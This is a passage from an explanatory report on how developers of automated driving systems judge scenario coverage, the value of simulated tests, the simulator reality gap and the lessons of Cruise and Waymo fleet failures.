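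Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts Hauer's finding that the number of categories makes no difference, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. One of Hauer's own data sets needed about 46,000 encounters, while the others needed 3,000, because some of its known categories were rarer than the imaginary one. In the last column of the table, where the imaginary category is the rarest, the number of categories hardly matters.

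The 9,841 scenes are more than enough when sorted into 64 categories, but fewer than a third of what is needed with 128. An engineer could therefore make the same recordings complete or incomplete by changing the number of categories. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose that number. More categories made the scenes within each one more alike, but did not help the network predict whether a car would change lanes.

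Two features of the study make it hard to apply the results to real roads. Roßberg and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of scenes with lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes, so the category frequencies are not those of ordinary traffic. The network also assigns every scene to its nearest category, however poor the match, so it cannot identify a new category. It would group the transporter with the backward-facing car with the other cut-ins, because the data contain only positions and speeds.

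Erwin de Gelder and colleagues have proposed a different approach, in which engineers tag scenarios. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) is about how to tell when a developer has collected enough driving data. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) is about whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. According to Roßberg and colleagues, both papers use the tags to estimate how scenarios are distributed and how well they cover the ODD.

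Tags help engineers find gaps in a plan. If an ODD includes rain and cyclists but no scenario has both tags, engineers know what to collect next. Statistical estimates also become steadier as recordings accumulate, so engineers can see when recording more cut-ins would teach them little. But Roßberg and colleagues object that the method relies heavily on expert knowledge and cannot detect a kind of scenario that no tag describes.

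Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, represent traffic as a graph in which each point is a road user and each line shows whether one is following another, driving alongside it or coming the other way. They defined 18 common patterns by hand, such as a cut-in at an intersection, and used software to search for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator.

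The comparison showed that a developer who relied on the simulated traffic would under-test some intersection situations. A cut-out at an intersection, in which the car ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. A pattern with oncoming traffic at an intersection appeared in 9.1% of the real scenes and 2.6% of the simulated ones. Simple car-following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% of scenes compared with 31.8% in real traffic.

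The 18 patterns covered only 62% of the points in the graphs, so many road users fitted none of them. The method can leave these road users unclassified, which is a useful warning that the patterns are incomplete. For scenes that fit no pattern, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar graphs close together. Engineers could then look for groups of real scenes with no simulated scene nearby. Both methods find situations that appear in the real recordings but not in the simulator, so they cannot detect a situation that is also missing from the recordings.

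Sorting millions of miles by hand would be slow. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, trained on 90,000 scenes from the fleet of the driverless-car company Nuro, that labels each scene with any of 68 types of conflict. The model takes about seven seconds per scene, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person. It scored 0.80 on a scale that combines missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect.

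That may be good enough to find a shortage of left-turn conflicts, but the Good–Turing estimate depends on very small counts. If a program wrongly reports a new category once in 10,000 encounters, a million encounters will produce 100 false single sightings, outnumbering the 40 real ones in the earlier example. SCOUT has the opposite limitation. It can't report a new category because it can choose only from its 68 types. These come from a study of human driving, so if a driverless car braked for a shadow, SCOUT might give the event a rear-end label but would not record the shadow.

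The choice of categories also affects the danger of an unlisted encounter. With a few broad categories, new ones almost never appear, but each may hide encounters that the ADS handles badly. With very narrow categories, new ones appear constantly and most are harmless. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as "rain", "cyclist" and "roadworks", allow more than a million combinations, so an engineer could see every feature within a day and never see most of the combinations.

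Ideally, the ADS would handle every encounter in a category equally well, so that testing a few would be enough, but engineers can define such categories only if they already understand how the ADS fails. Recent work does not remove this difficulty. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of tests within a category but takes the set of categories as given. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies and found no standard measures for evaluating generated scenarios.

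### Koopman's heavy tail

Even if the categories are perfect, there may be too many rare categories to find and fix. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each company tests its car for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
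| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Typical result of a billion miles | Each kind appears about 10 times | About 1% of kinds appear |
| Miles per surprise after repairs | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The figure of 22 billion miles is calculated from Koopman's example and assumes that every repair works. The second company repairs about 1,000 faults with almost no benefit because its surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of very rare event that together they remain common.

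*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post that introduces Koopman's paper on the subject, warns that a heavy tail could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing ineffective. The problem also applies to test suites because, as Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out, a system debugged until it passes is free only of the bugs that the suite can find.

The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes the two cars. The first company would see almost no surprises that occurred exactly once. The second would see about 990, and dividing that by a billion miles gives the correct rate of unseen surprises, one per 1.01 million miles. Engineers can therefore estimate how often surprises will occur even when the tail is heavy, provided they recognise each one as new, but they can't reduce that rate much by repairing faults one at a time.

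Whether real traffic has such a tail has to be settled with data, and Koopman puts a question mark beside the claim in the 2018 slides. One common model makes the frequency of the i-th most common category proportional to 1/i^β, so a lower β means a heavier tail. Under this model, the total probability of unseen categories falls roughly in proportion to n^(−(β−1)/β) as the number of encounters, n, grows. Mobileye's *driving the long tail*, an opinion piece from a supplier of driving systems, argues that driving data are long-tailed and uses β = 1.25 as an example.

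If the rare categories in the earlier illustration follow this model, the rate of unlisted encounters after a million miles is 4,000 per 100 million miles. If one in 1,000 of these encounters is fatal, the rate has to fall to 1,090 per 100 million miles.

| β | Fall in unseen probability from ten times the driving | Total miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 13.5 million |
| 1.5 | 54% | 49 million |
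| 1.25 | 37% | 665 million |

Human drivers could record 13.5 million miles fairly easily. Recording 665 million would take 100,000 cars about eight months, which a large carmaker might manage. Engineers would also have to analyse the recordings and make the ADS safe in every new category. A developer could learn a lot about β by plotting the number of new categories against the miles recorded. A curve that flattens quickly would be good evidence against Koopman's pessimistic example, at least for that ODD and that set of categories.

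### Changing roads and dangers that only a machine meets

An estimate based on recordings describes only the traffic at the time and place they were made. A new kind of vehicle may appear a year later, or the developer may expand to a city with different habits. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* lists local examples from everyday life, including chairs that reserve parking spaces, as well as Halloween and the traffic outside schools on the first day of term, both of which would be missing from even ten million miles recorded in July.

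Such events also cluster. After a snowfall or a power cut, thousands of cars may meet the same unfamiliar situation within an hour. The formulas treat these as thousands of independent encounters, but for finding new categories they are closer to one. A developer should therefore spread the recordings over seasons and places, because a million miles from 100 cities will usually reveal more new situations than a million miles from one city.

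The hardest objection concerns situations that seem ordinary to human drivers but are dangerous for software. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks. Koopman's 2018 slides show other software failing to detect a cyclist in front of a dark vehicle and a person next to a light pole.

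Recordings of human driving include scenes that an automated driving system (ADS) might handle badly, but do not mark them as dangerous. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian in bright yellow, a million encounters contain about 100, and an engineer will probably class them all as pedestrians. That category is common, so it adds nothing to the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of meeting an unseen category. Yet the ADS might fail to detect any of those 100 people. The estimate would be correct for the engineer's list of categories, but the risk would be much higher than it suggested.

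Koopman therefore defines an edge case as something scarce in the training data, even if it is common on the road. Combinations of familiar objects can also be scarce. At a stop sign on a fixed pole with a person's hand resting on it, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. The training data may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but too few examples of this difference.

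Developers can look for these cases by replaying human recordings through the ADS and grouping encounters by how the software reacts. Unexplained hard braking, or losing track of a pedestrian for half a second, would then be its own category. This improves on sorting by traffic alone, but it gives up one advantage of human recordings, which is that they don't depend on the software version. The developer has to repeat the count after each update because the software's reactions may change.

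### Limiting harm without listing its causes

Developers don't need a complete library if the ADS can safely handle situations missing from it. An ADS that avoids solid objects in general should avoid a sofa on the motorway, even if no test has ever included one. Engineers can also program the car to slow down or stop when its uncertainty is high, and restrict where and how fast it drives. Each of these protections lowers the share of encounters outside the library that are fatal, but developers need separate evidence that each one works.

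To measure general competence, a developer could withhold some categories of situation from training and tuning, then test how the ADS handles them. Results from familiar categories would be a poor measure, because engineers have already used those categories to improve the software. The withheld categories should also resemble those that arise on real roads, because a test made up entirely of invented ones would measure only how well the car handles situations engineers can imagine.

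At 4,000 unlisted encounters per 100 million miles, fewer than one in 3,670 can be fatal if deaths from them are to stay below the human rate. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 11,000 unlisted encounters without a death. A simulator could run that many overnight, but the result would depend on how realistic they were. Collecting them on the road would take 275 million miles, the same as RAND's figure. Counting injuries or near misses would give an answer sooner, if those predict deaths.

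A car can fall back on cautious behaviour only if it detects that something is wrong. Koopman's 2018 slides describe one design, in which a simple checker blocks any action by the complex driving software that breaks set limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. Engineers can then concentrate their strictest safety work on a small program. But if the checker receives the same faulty list of objects as the driving software, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the sensors have missed. The slides have question marks in place of a method for validating machine-learned perception.

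The developer would need to measure how often the fallback detects unfamiliar situations, how often it stops the car needlessly and how dangerous the stops are. Suppose it catches 90% of the 4,000 unlisted encounters, one in 1,000 of the rest is fatal, and one stop in 10,000 leads to a death. Unlisted situations would then cause 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles, 0.4 from missed encounters and 0.36 from stops. That is far fewer than the four expected without the fallback, but deaths from listed dangers could add only a little before the total exceeded the human rate.

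Two details could reverse this result. If the 10% of encounters that the fallback misses include all those that would have been fatal, the four deaths remain. Needless stops may matter even more. Unlisted encounters occur only once every 25,000 miles in this example. If the car also stops needlessly once every 1,000 miles, it would make 100,000 such stops over 100 million miles, which would cause ten deaths at the same risk per stop.

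Companies often design their cars to request help from a person when the software is uncertain. Koopman considers remote assistants necessary for general robotaxi service at present and lists the conditions for them to work: the car must detect that it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene and have enough time and control to act, and the company must limit the assistant's own mistakes. The first condition is especially difficult to meet because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

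A remote service also has to cope with many requests at once. If a power cut causes 1,000 cars to ask for help within ten minutes and each request takes a minute, the company needs at least 100 assistants to answer them all in that time. Average response times from quiet days would not show whether it has enough. Evidence for remote assistance should therefore include response times during large disruptions, as well as the outcomes of requests and cases in which the car should have asked for help but did not.

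ODD limits can remove whole groups of unlisted situations. A car that does not drive in snow will not meet the unusual things that happen only in snow, whether or not anyone has described them. A low speed limit helps even when the cause of a crash is unexpected, because a car at 25 mph has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 50 mph. The developer would need recordings from inside the ODD to show that fewer new categories of situation appear there. It would also need evidence that the car recognises the ODD's boundary and rarely crosses it, as the Waymo did when a routing error sent it onto US 101.

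But engineers have to define these limits by conditions they already know about, such as rain, speed and type of road. A ban on driving in snow, for example, would not stop a driverless car from encountering a transporter carrying a backward-facing car on a sunny afternoon.

Koopman expects that acceptable handling of novel edge cases is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Waymo's record is evidence against a very pessimistic reading of that forecast. Its 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death covers contact crashes of every kind, including any caused by situations missing from a library. If such situations were both frequent and usually harmful to this fleet in its present cities, the reduction should be much smaller. But this evidence came from road mileage, and a developer without such a record can't apply it to different software.

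## Do simulated passes hold for untested values and on real roads?

A developer without a road record like Waymo's has to rely mainly on simulated passes. Every motorway library contains cut-ins, so suppose an ADS brakes safely in simulation when a car travelling 20 km/h slower cuts in 12 metres ahead. That pass does not by itself show that the ADS could also cope with an untested gap of 14 metres, or that it would brake safely on a real motorway.

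### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testers of driverless cars often run the most difficult cases and assume that the ADS can handle the rest. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call an ADS rational if passing a harder test implies passing the easier ones. One test is harder than another if it leaves fewer safe ways to drive, all of which would also be safe in the easier test.

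For example, a car waits 10 metres before the point where its path crosses a main road with a 50 km/h limit. One vehicle is approaching on the main road at the limit, and another is standing still beyond the crossing point. If the car accelerates at 2.5 m/s², it reaches the crossing point after 2.8 seconds, while the approaching vehicle covers 39 metres. Braking at 5 m/s², the car then needs another 5 metres to stop behind the stationary vehicle. Ignoring the vehicles' lengths, the car can go only if the approaching vehicle is more than 39 metres away and the stationary one is more than 5 metres past the crossing point.

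*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the driving system is rational, so if it crosses safely at distances of 40 and 6 metres, it can also cross safely when both distances are larger. A few tests near the limit could then replace a whole grid of tests. Li, Sifakis and colleagues considered this an assumption that any well-designed system must satisfy.

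In 2025 they checked it in simulation on eight open systems. Four were modular, with separate programs for perception, planning and control: Apollo, Autoware, and the systems associated with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The other four were end-to-end systems based on neural networks. They tested each one on merging, lane changes, and intersections with yield signs or traffic lights. Five of the eight failed some tests after passing harder ones.

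| System | Type | Where it failed easier tests | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merging | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Lane change | 3.8% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | Merging | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merging | 4.9% |
| MILE | End-to-end | Intersection with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Apollo | Modular | Lane change | 3.9% |

These are shares of the tests that the researchers chose, so they are not failure rates in traffic. They are much smaller than the failure shares near the limit, where the ADS must decide whether to wait or go. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight systems misjudged that decision in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. Testers know where to look for those failures, but failures in easy cases can turn up anywhere, and a tester who runs only hard cases will miss them.

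Changes that should make no difference can also affect the result. In one test, LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merging point. When the researchers added a second vehicle 45 metres away, behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but the second vehicle did not change the room ahead of the first. According to Li and colleagues, some systems pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole arrangement on the map.

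They did not test any commercial system, so the results do not show how often software such as Waymo's fails easier cases. A commercial developer would have to run easy cases as well as hard ones to find out. This check also matters for accelerated evaluation. In the earlier one-cause example, a safe run at X = 13 counted as proof that all milder encounters were safe, but that inference is valid only if the ADS is rational.

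### Starting halfway through a manoeuvre

Testers would also like one long test to cover the shorter ones inside it. A car that brakes from 30 m/s (108 km/h) passes through 27.5 m/s (99 km/h) on its way to a stop. If it stops in time, a car that starts braking at 27.5 m/s with the same distance left should stop in time too. Li and colleagues call an ADS determinate if a manoeuvre that is safe from its start is also safe when started from any state along it.

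Constant braking has this property. At 6 m/s², a car needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s. It slows to 27.5 m/s in the first 12 metres and stops in the remaining 63, the same distance that a car starting at 27.5 m/s needs.

Apollo's braking distance from a given speed depended on whether it started braking at that speed or was already slowing down. When it started braking at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26.0 metres more than it needed from that speed after slowing from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 metres. All eight systems lacked determinacy in acceleration, and all except LGSVL lacked it in braking.

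One possible explanation is that a car slowing from 30 m/s already has its brakes on when it reaches 27.5 m/s, while a car that starts at 27.5 m/s still has to apply them. At that speed, a car travels 26 metres during a delay of just under a second. If this is the cause, testers can deal with it by recording how hard the car is already braking as part of its state, or by starting tests at several speeds.

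A tester who overlooks the difference could still approve a dangerous car. In the constant-braking example, a car that had only 63 metres available and lost the first 26 would hit the obstacle at about 64 km/h. The longer test from 30 m/s would not have revealed this danger.

The Carla system had a similar problem when accelerating through an intersection. Starting at 5 m/s, it crossed safely ahead of an approaching vehicle. The researchers then started a new test from a point partway through that run, when the system had travelled 2.7 metres and reached 6.3 m/s, with the approaching vehicle where it had been at that moment. This time the system accelerated more gently, and the two vehicles collided.

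### Covering every case or estimating a rate

Li and colleagues conclude that, without determinacy, even checking that a car brakes before an obstacle may take an infinite number of tests. This helps to explain why Sifakis, in his October 2026 interview with 肖, dismissed simulated mileage that has no coverage criterion. Such a criterion lets the result of one test count for many others, but if an ADS is neither rational nor determinate, the result may not apply to any other test.

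Sifakis also described driving as a combination of about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately but must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Counting repeats, fifteen manoeuvres can form 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three. Sifakis has advised the Chinese ride-hailing company CaoCao since June 2026, and the interview presents the company's plan to verify stopping and passenger pick-up step by step as a good example. His praise for the plan may therefore deserve some caution, but his criticism of mileage claims applies to the whole industry.

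Statistically, a tester can estimate how often an ADS fails without knowing which cases it fails, just as a pollster can estimate vote shares from a random sample of voters even if neighbours vote differently. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario as an average over traffic, so it exists however irregularly the failures are scattered. If the ADS gets through a random sample of encounters without a crash, the tester can therefore put an upper limit on its crash rate, as with failure-free miles, even if the ADS sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same encounter.

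Suppose an ADS passes every hard cut-in but fails one in 1,000 of the easy ones, which make up 99% of all cut-ins. Testing only hard cut-ins will never reveal the fault. A random sample of 3,000 cut-ins has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

Li and colleagues accept that random sampling and importance sampling can estimate failure rates, though they note that random sampling needs a great many scenarios. They also object that many of the passes in a clean record are luck. In their example, two cars approach a merging point at the same speed and collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If each distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 metres, a car that ignores all other traffic will pass 81% of the tests. This is a serious objection to counting passes, but not to estimating a failure rate, because luck also prevents crashes on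 the road. If the simulated distances match those in traffic, the estimate will include luck in the right proportion.

Random sampling therefore does not require rationality or determinacy, but importance sampling loses much of its advantage if failures are scattered among easy encounters. A tester who oversampled only hard encounters would probably miss those failures, as with the shadow crashes in the two-cause example.

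The two sides also assume different standards. Li and colleagues say that a driverless car should fail only about once in 100 million hours. At RAND's average speed of 25 miles per hour, that is one failure in 2.5 billion miles, about 27 times rarer than deaths in traffic with human drivers. A regulator who only wants driverless cars to be safer than human drivers can accept much weaker evidence.

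Even the stricter standard would need only about 7.5 billion failure-free miles at 95% confidence. The 10 billion accident-free simulated miles that Sifakis criticises would meet that standard if they came from a single software version, traffic situations occurred at realistic frequencies, and the simulator behaved like the road. The strongest part of his argument is therefore his demand that companies relate simulated miles to real ones and state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

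### Three ways a simulator can be wrong

A simulator can hide failures that would happen on the road, creating false confidence that can put a dangerous car into traffic. It can also produce failures that would not happen on the road, and these false alarms waste engineers' time. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two problems in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. The main errors come from simulating the sensors, the vehicle's dynamics and the behaviour of other road users.

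Errors in simulated sensor data change what the ADS detects. A simulator may draw a pedestrian too clearly, leave out reflections from a wet road, or make shadows so faint that a car that would brake for them on the road doesn't brake in the test. Errors in the simulated vehicle dynamics change how the car responds to a command. If the simulated car stops in 40 metres and the real one needs 45, the simulator will record near misses in some situations where the real car would crash.

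Errors in the simulated behaviour of other road users can make a test too easy or too hard, as log replay can. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous traffic. The other vehicles were responsible for 151 (79%), so counting all 192 against the ADS would give a developer a poor idea of its faults.

Research has concentrated on sensors. Of the 235 studies, 84 deal only with perception, 21 only with vehicle dynamics and control, and 15 only with how other road users behave. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as the quality of the simulated sensor data and how the ADS then drove. Most therefore give little evidence that a more realistic simulator produced more accurate test results, because a visible improvement in a camera image may have no effect on braking.

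The direct way to check a simulated result is to repeat the test with a real car. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020, specifying scenarios in a simulator and then running matching ones with a real vehicle. The main strength of this comparison is that it checks all parts of the simulation together. But if a simulated near miss does not recur on the track, the tester has to work out whether the sensors, the brakes or the other vehicle's behaviour caused the difference.

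### A small car in two rooms

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separated some of these causes using a small indoor car that had to stay in its lane and avoid stationary obstacles. They tested an end-to-end system that used a camera and a modular one that used a depth sensor.

They ran each system in full simulation, on the real car, and in two mixed arrangements. In one, the real car moved around the track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, it used its real sensors, and a computer added virtual objects to their data. Neither system failed in any arrangement when the obstacles were in easy positions. The table shows the failures when one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it, and when the end-to-end system drove in an unfamiliar room.

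| | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated how well the modular system would perform and underestimated the end-to-end system. In the new room, it overestimated the end-to-end system too. A developer could not have corrected for these errors with a safety margin, because the simulator was too easy in some tests and too hard in others.

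To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. It then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the real failures had come from errors in detecting obstacles. These errors had not shown up in simulation because the simulated data was clean. For the end-to-end system, replacing the simulated car with the real one did not change the results as long as the camera images were simulated, so the images probably caused the difference between its simulated and real runs.

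Given the same commands, the simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one, turned left with a 45% smaller radius and stopped in 12% less distance. These large errors affected whether tests passed or failed less than the sensor data did. But on a full-size car at motorway speed, a 12% error in braking distance could easily decide whether a test ends in a collision.

The number of runs was small. If the modular system had the same failure rate in both settings, all four of its failures would occur in one setting by chance about 8% of the time. The end-to-end system failed five times in simulation and never in reality, and under the same assumption the chance of that is below 1%. The experiment also had no moving traffic, so it could not reveal errors in how the simulator models other road users. It is good evidence that a simulator can both overstate and understate failures, but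 not of how often this happens with a full-size robotaxi.

### Comparing 500 road scenarios with 2,000 simulated ones

A developer using a simulator to estimate risk needs it to give about the same failure rate as the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test for this. The tester chooses how large a difference to tolerate and how confident to be that the difference is smaller. In their invented example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance is two percentage points, and the required confidence is 95%.

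The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones:

road rate = 17 / 500 = 0.034

simulated rate = 45 / 2,000 = 0.0225

The difference is 0.0115. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to the limited samples, is

√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) = 0.0088

If the difference is normally distributed with this spread, about 83% of the distribution lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The test requires at least 95%, so the simulator fails.

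Zhao and colleagues then suppose the tester doubles the simulated runs to 4,000 and sees 102 near misses, which raises the confidence to 91%. The confidence rises mostly because the simulated rate happens to move closer to the road rate. If the simulated rate had stayed at 0.0225, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence only to 84%, and even an unlimited number would have left it at about 85%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, so adding simulated runs cannot replace further road driving.

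The tester then improves the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. The confidence rises to just over 95%, so the simulator passes. The tester runs 50,000 more scenarios and obtains a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. But this interval applies only to the rate in the simulator. The test allows the rate on the road to differ by up to two percentage points, so it could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%.

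A simulator can also pass for the wrong reasons. If all the near misses on the road came from braking for shadows, and all the simulated ones from late reactions to cut-ins, the rates could still be identical even though the simulator had missed the real fault and produced a false one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that matching rates can hide very different failures, so they do not intend the test to replace other measures of fidelity. Comparing the individual near misses would be a sensible addition.

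### When there are no failures to compare

The test is much weaker when failures are rare. Suppose the tester looks for crashes instead of near misses and finds none in the 500 road scenarios or the 2,000 simulated ones. Both estimated rates and the standard error are then zero, so the results would agree perfectly under the formula. But at 95% confidence, the crash rate could be as high as 6,000 per million scenarios on the road and 1,500 per million in simulation.

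An ADS that crashes in one of every 1,000 road scenarios has about a 61% chance of completing 500 without a crash. If it does, a simulator in which it never crashes would seem to match the road exactly. The tolerance of two percentage points may be reasonable when 3% of scenarios end in a near miss, but it is 20,000 times a crash rate of one per million.

A tester could instead set a limit on the relative difference, such as requiring the simulated crash rate to be within 20% of the real one. But measuring a real rate of one crash per million scenarios that precisely would take about 96 million road scenarios, as in the one-cause example. A developer who could collect that many would have little need for the simulator to estimate the crash rate, at least for the software version used to collect them.

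Developers therefore have to check the simulator on quantities they can observe more often, such as detection distances and when braking begins, as the European credibility assessment does. These comparisons can expose a bad simulator quickly. To use them to support a claim about crashes, developers also have to argue that the simulator remains accurate in the rare cases where crashes happen. For example, agreement in thousands of ordinary stops is little evidence that the simulator models braking on ice accurately.

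Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the test results with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully engineers built it, but they leave the method to future work. They also propose repeating the comparison after launch, when the fleet has supplied more road data, and treating missed hazards more strictly than false alarms.

### What testers in the industry report

For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people for about an hour each on how they deal with these problems. The interviewees worked at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium. They included engineers, testers, managers and a researcher, and had two to 12 years of experience in automated driving.

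The participants said that rare situations are hard to anticipate and that they do not know when they have covered enough. They use road data and AI to add to their scenario collections, but none described an established method for deciding whether a collection is complete or realistic. One warned that programs that search for critical scenarios can produce situations unlike real driving. Some relied partly on experience to decide when to stop testing, and time and budgets also limited testing.

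Participants did not think a simulator had to be realistic in every respect. One good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. Gaussian splatting, a reconstruction technique that some developers use to create new camera views, may make scenes more realistic, but participants said materials and reflections remain a problem.

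One participant said that even passes in a perfect simulator may not hold on the road if the car runs a different version of the software from the one tested. Engineers often compress a neural network so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer, and the compressed version may behave differently. Companies respond by rerunning the simulations on the compressed network.

With nine participants, the study is too small to show how common these problems are. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine through people they already knew, and they relied on participants' accounts rather than inspecting test records. Still, the participants test these systems for a living and have little reason to exaggerate how uncertain their own evidence is.

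One tester also described critical failures that appear only occasionally and are hard to reproduce, even under the same conditions. Participants knew of no general solution. These failures make repairs difficult to check, because a rerun may pass even if the fault is still there.

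## What failures in deployed fleets reveal about testing

When a driverless car fails in public service, its testers may never have thought of the situation, or may have listed it but released a car that handled it badly. The car may also handle a single difficulty well but fail when several coincide, or when hundreds of cars meet the same one at once.

Companies keep most of their scenario libraries private, so outsiders have to infer what they contain from recall filings, investigations and public statements. In five well-known cases, the company had planned for at least part of the situation.

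| Case | What the company had planned for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Pulling over after a collision | The car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it |
| Waymo, from September 2025 | Waiting for school buses and keeping out of their way | Cars stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Crossing junctions with dark traffic lights | Too many cars asked remote staff for confirmation at once |
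| Waymo, April 2026 | Detecting flood water | The car slowed down and drove in |
| Zoox, June 2026 | Detecting smoke and avoiding fire scenes | The car entered a fire scene hidden by smoke |

### The Cruise collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise said in its recall filing the following month that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

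A car could have this fault and still pass one test with a pedestrian in the road and another that required it to pull over after a side impact. Many collision tests would also end too early to reveal it. If the simulator stops at contact and estimates injuries from the impact speed, the test doesn't cover what the car does next.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said the new software would have kept the car still in that collision. That checks the repair against one concrete scenario. Cruise never resumed driverless service, so there is no fleet record of how the repair worked in other scenarios.

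### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also have a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how the two rules conflicted. A software release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Cars waiting for a school bus then sometimes drove on to clear the way, because the software treated them as blocking the bus.

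The rule about priority vehicles was older and had not caused this behaviour before, so a pass with the previous release would have been no evidence about the new one. Even rerunning the school-bus tests might not have been enough. Austin's school district counted about 1.5 violations a week, while EVMagz reports Waymo as saying that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. If a car failed in one encounter out of 2,000, 100 representative tests would miss the fault about 95% of the time.

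Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo repaired all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo states that it made the repair after "successful validation" but does not describe the tests in the filing.

*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, a letter from Austin ISD's lawyers dated 20 November 2025, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, and in one of those a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the repair. Later violations are harder to explain that way. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January.

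*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case from January. On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

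The car drove on because a human assistant gave it the wrong answer, not to get out of the bus's way, so the November repair may have worked as intended. The car would pass a simulation in which the assistant always answers correctly. The car's question also shows that its software was unsure about a bus with flashing lights in good weather. Waymo has since collected data on different light patterns with the district, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

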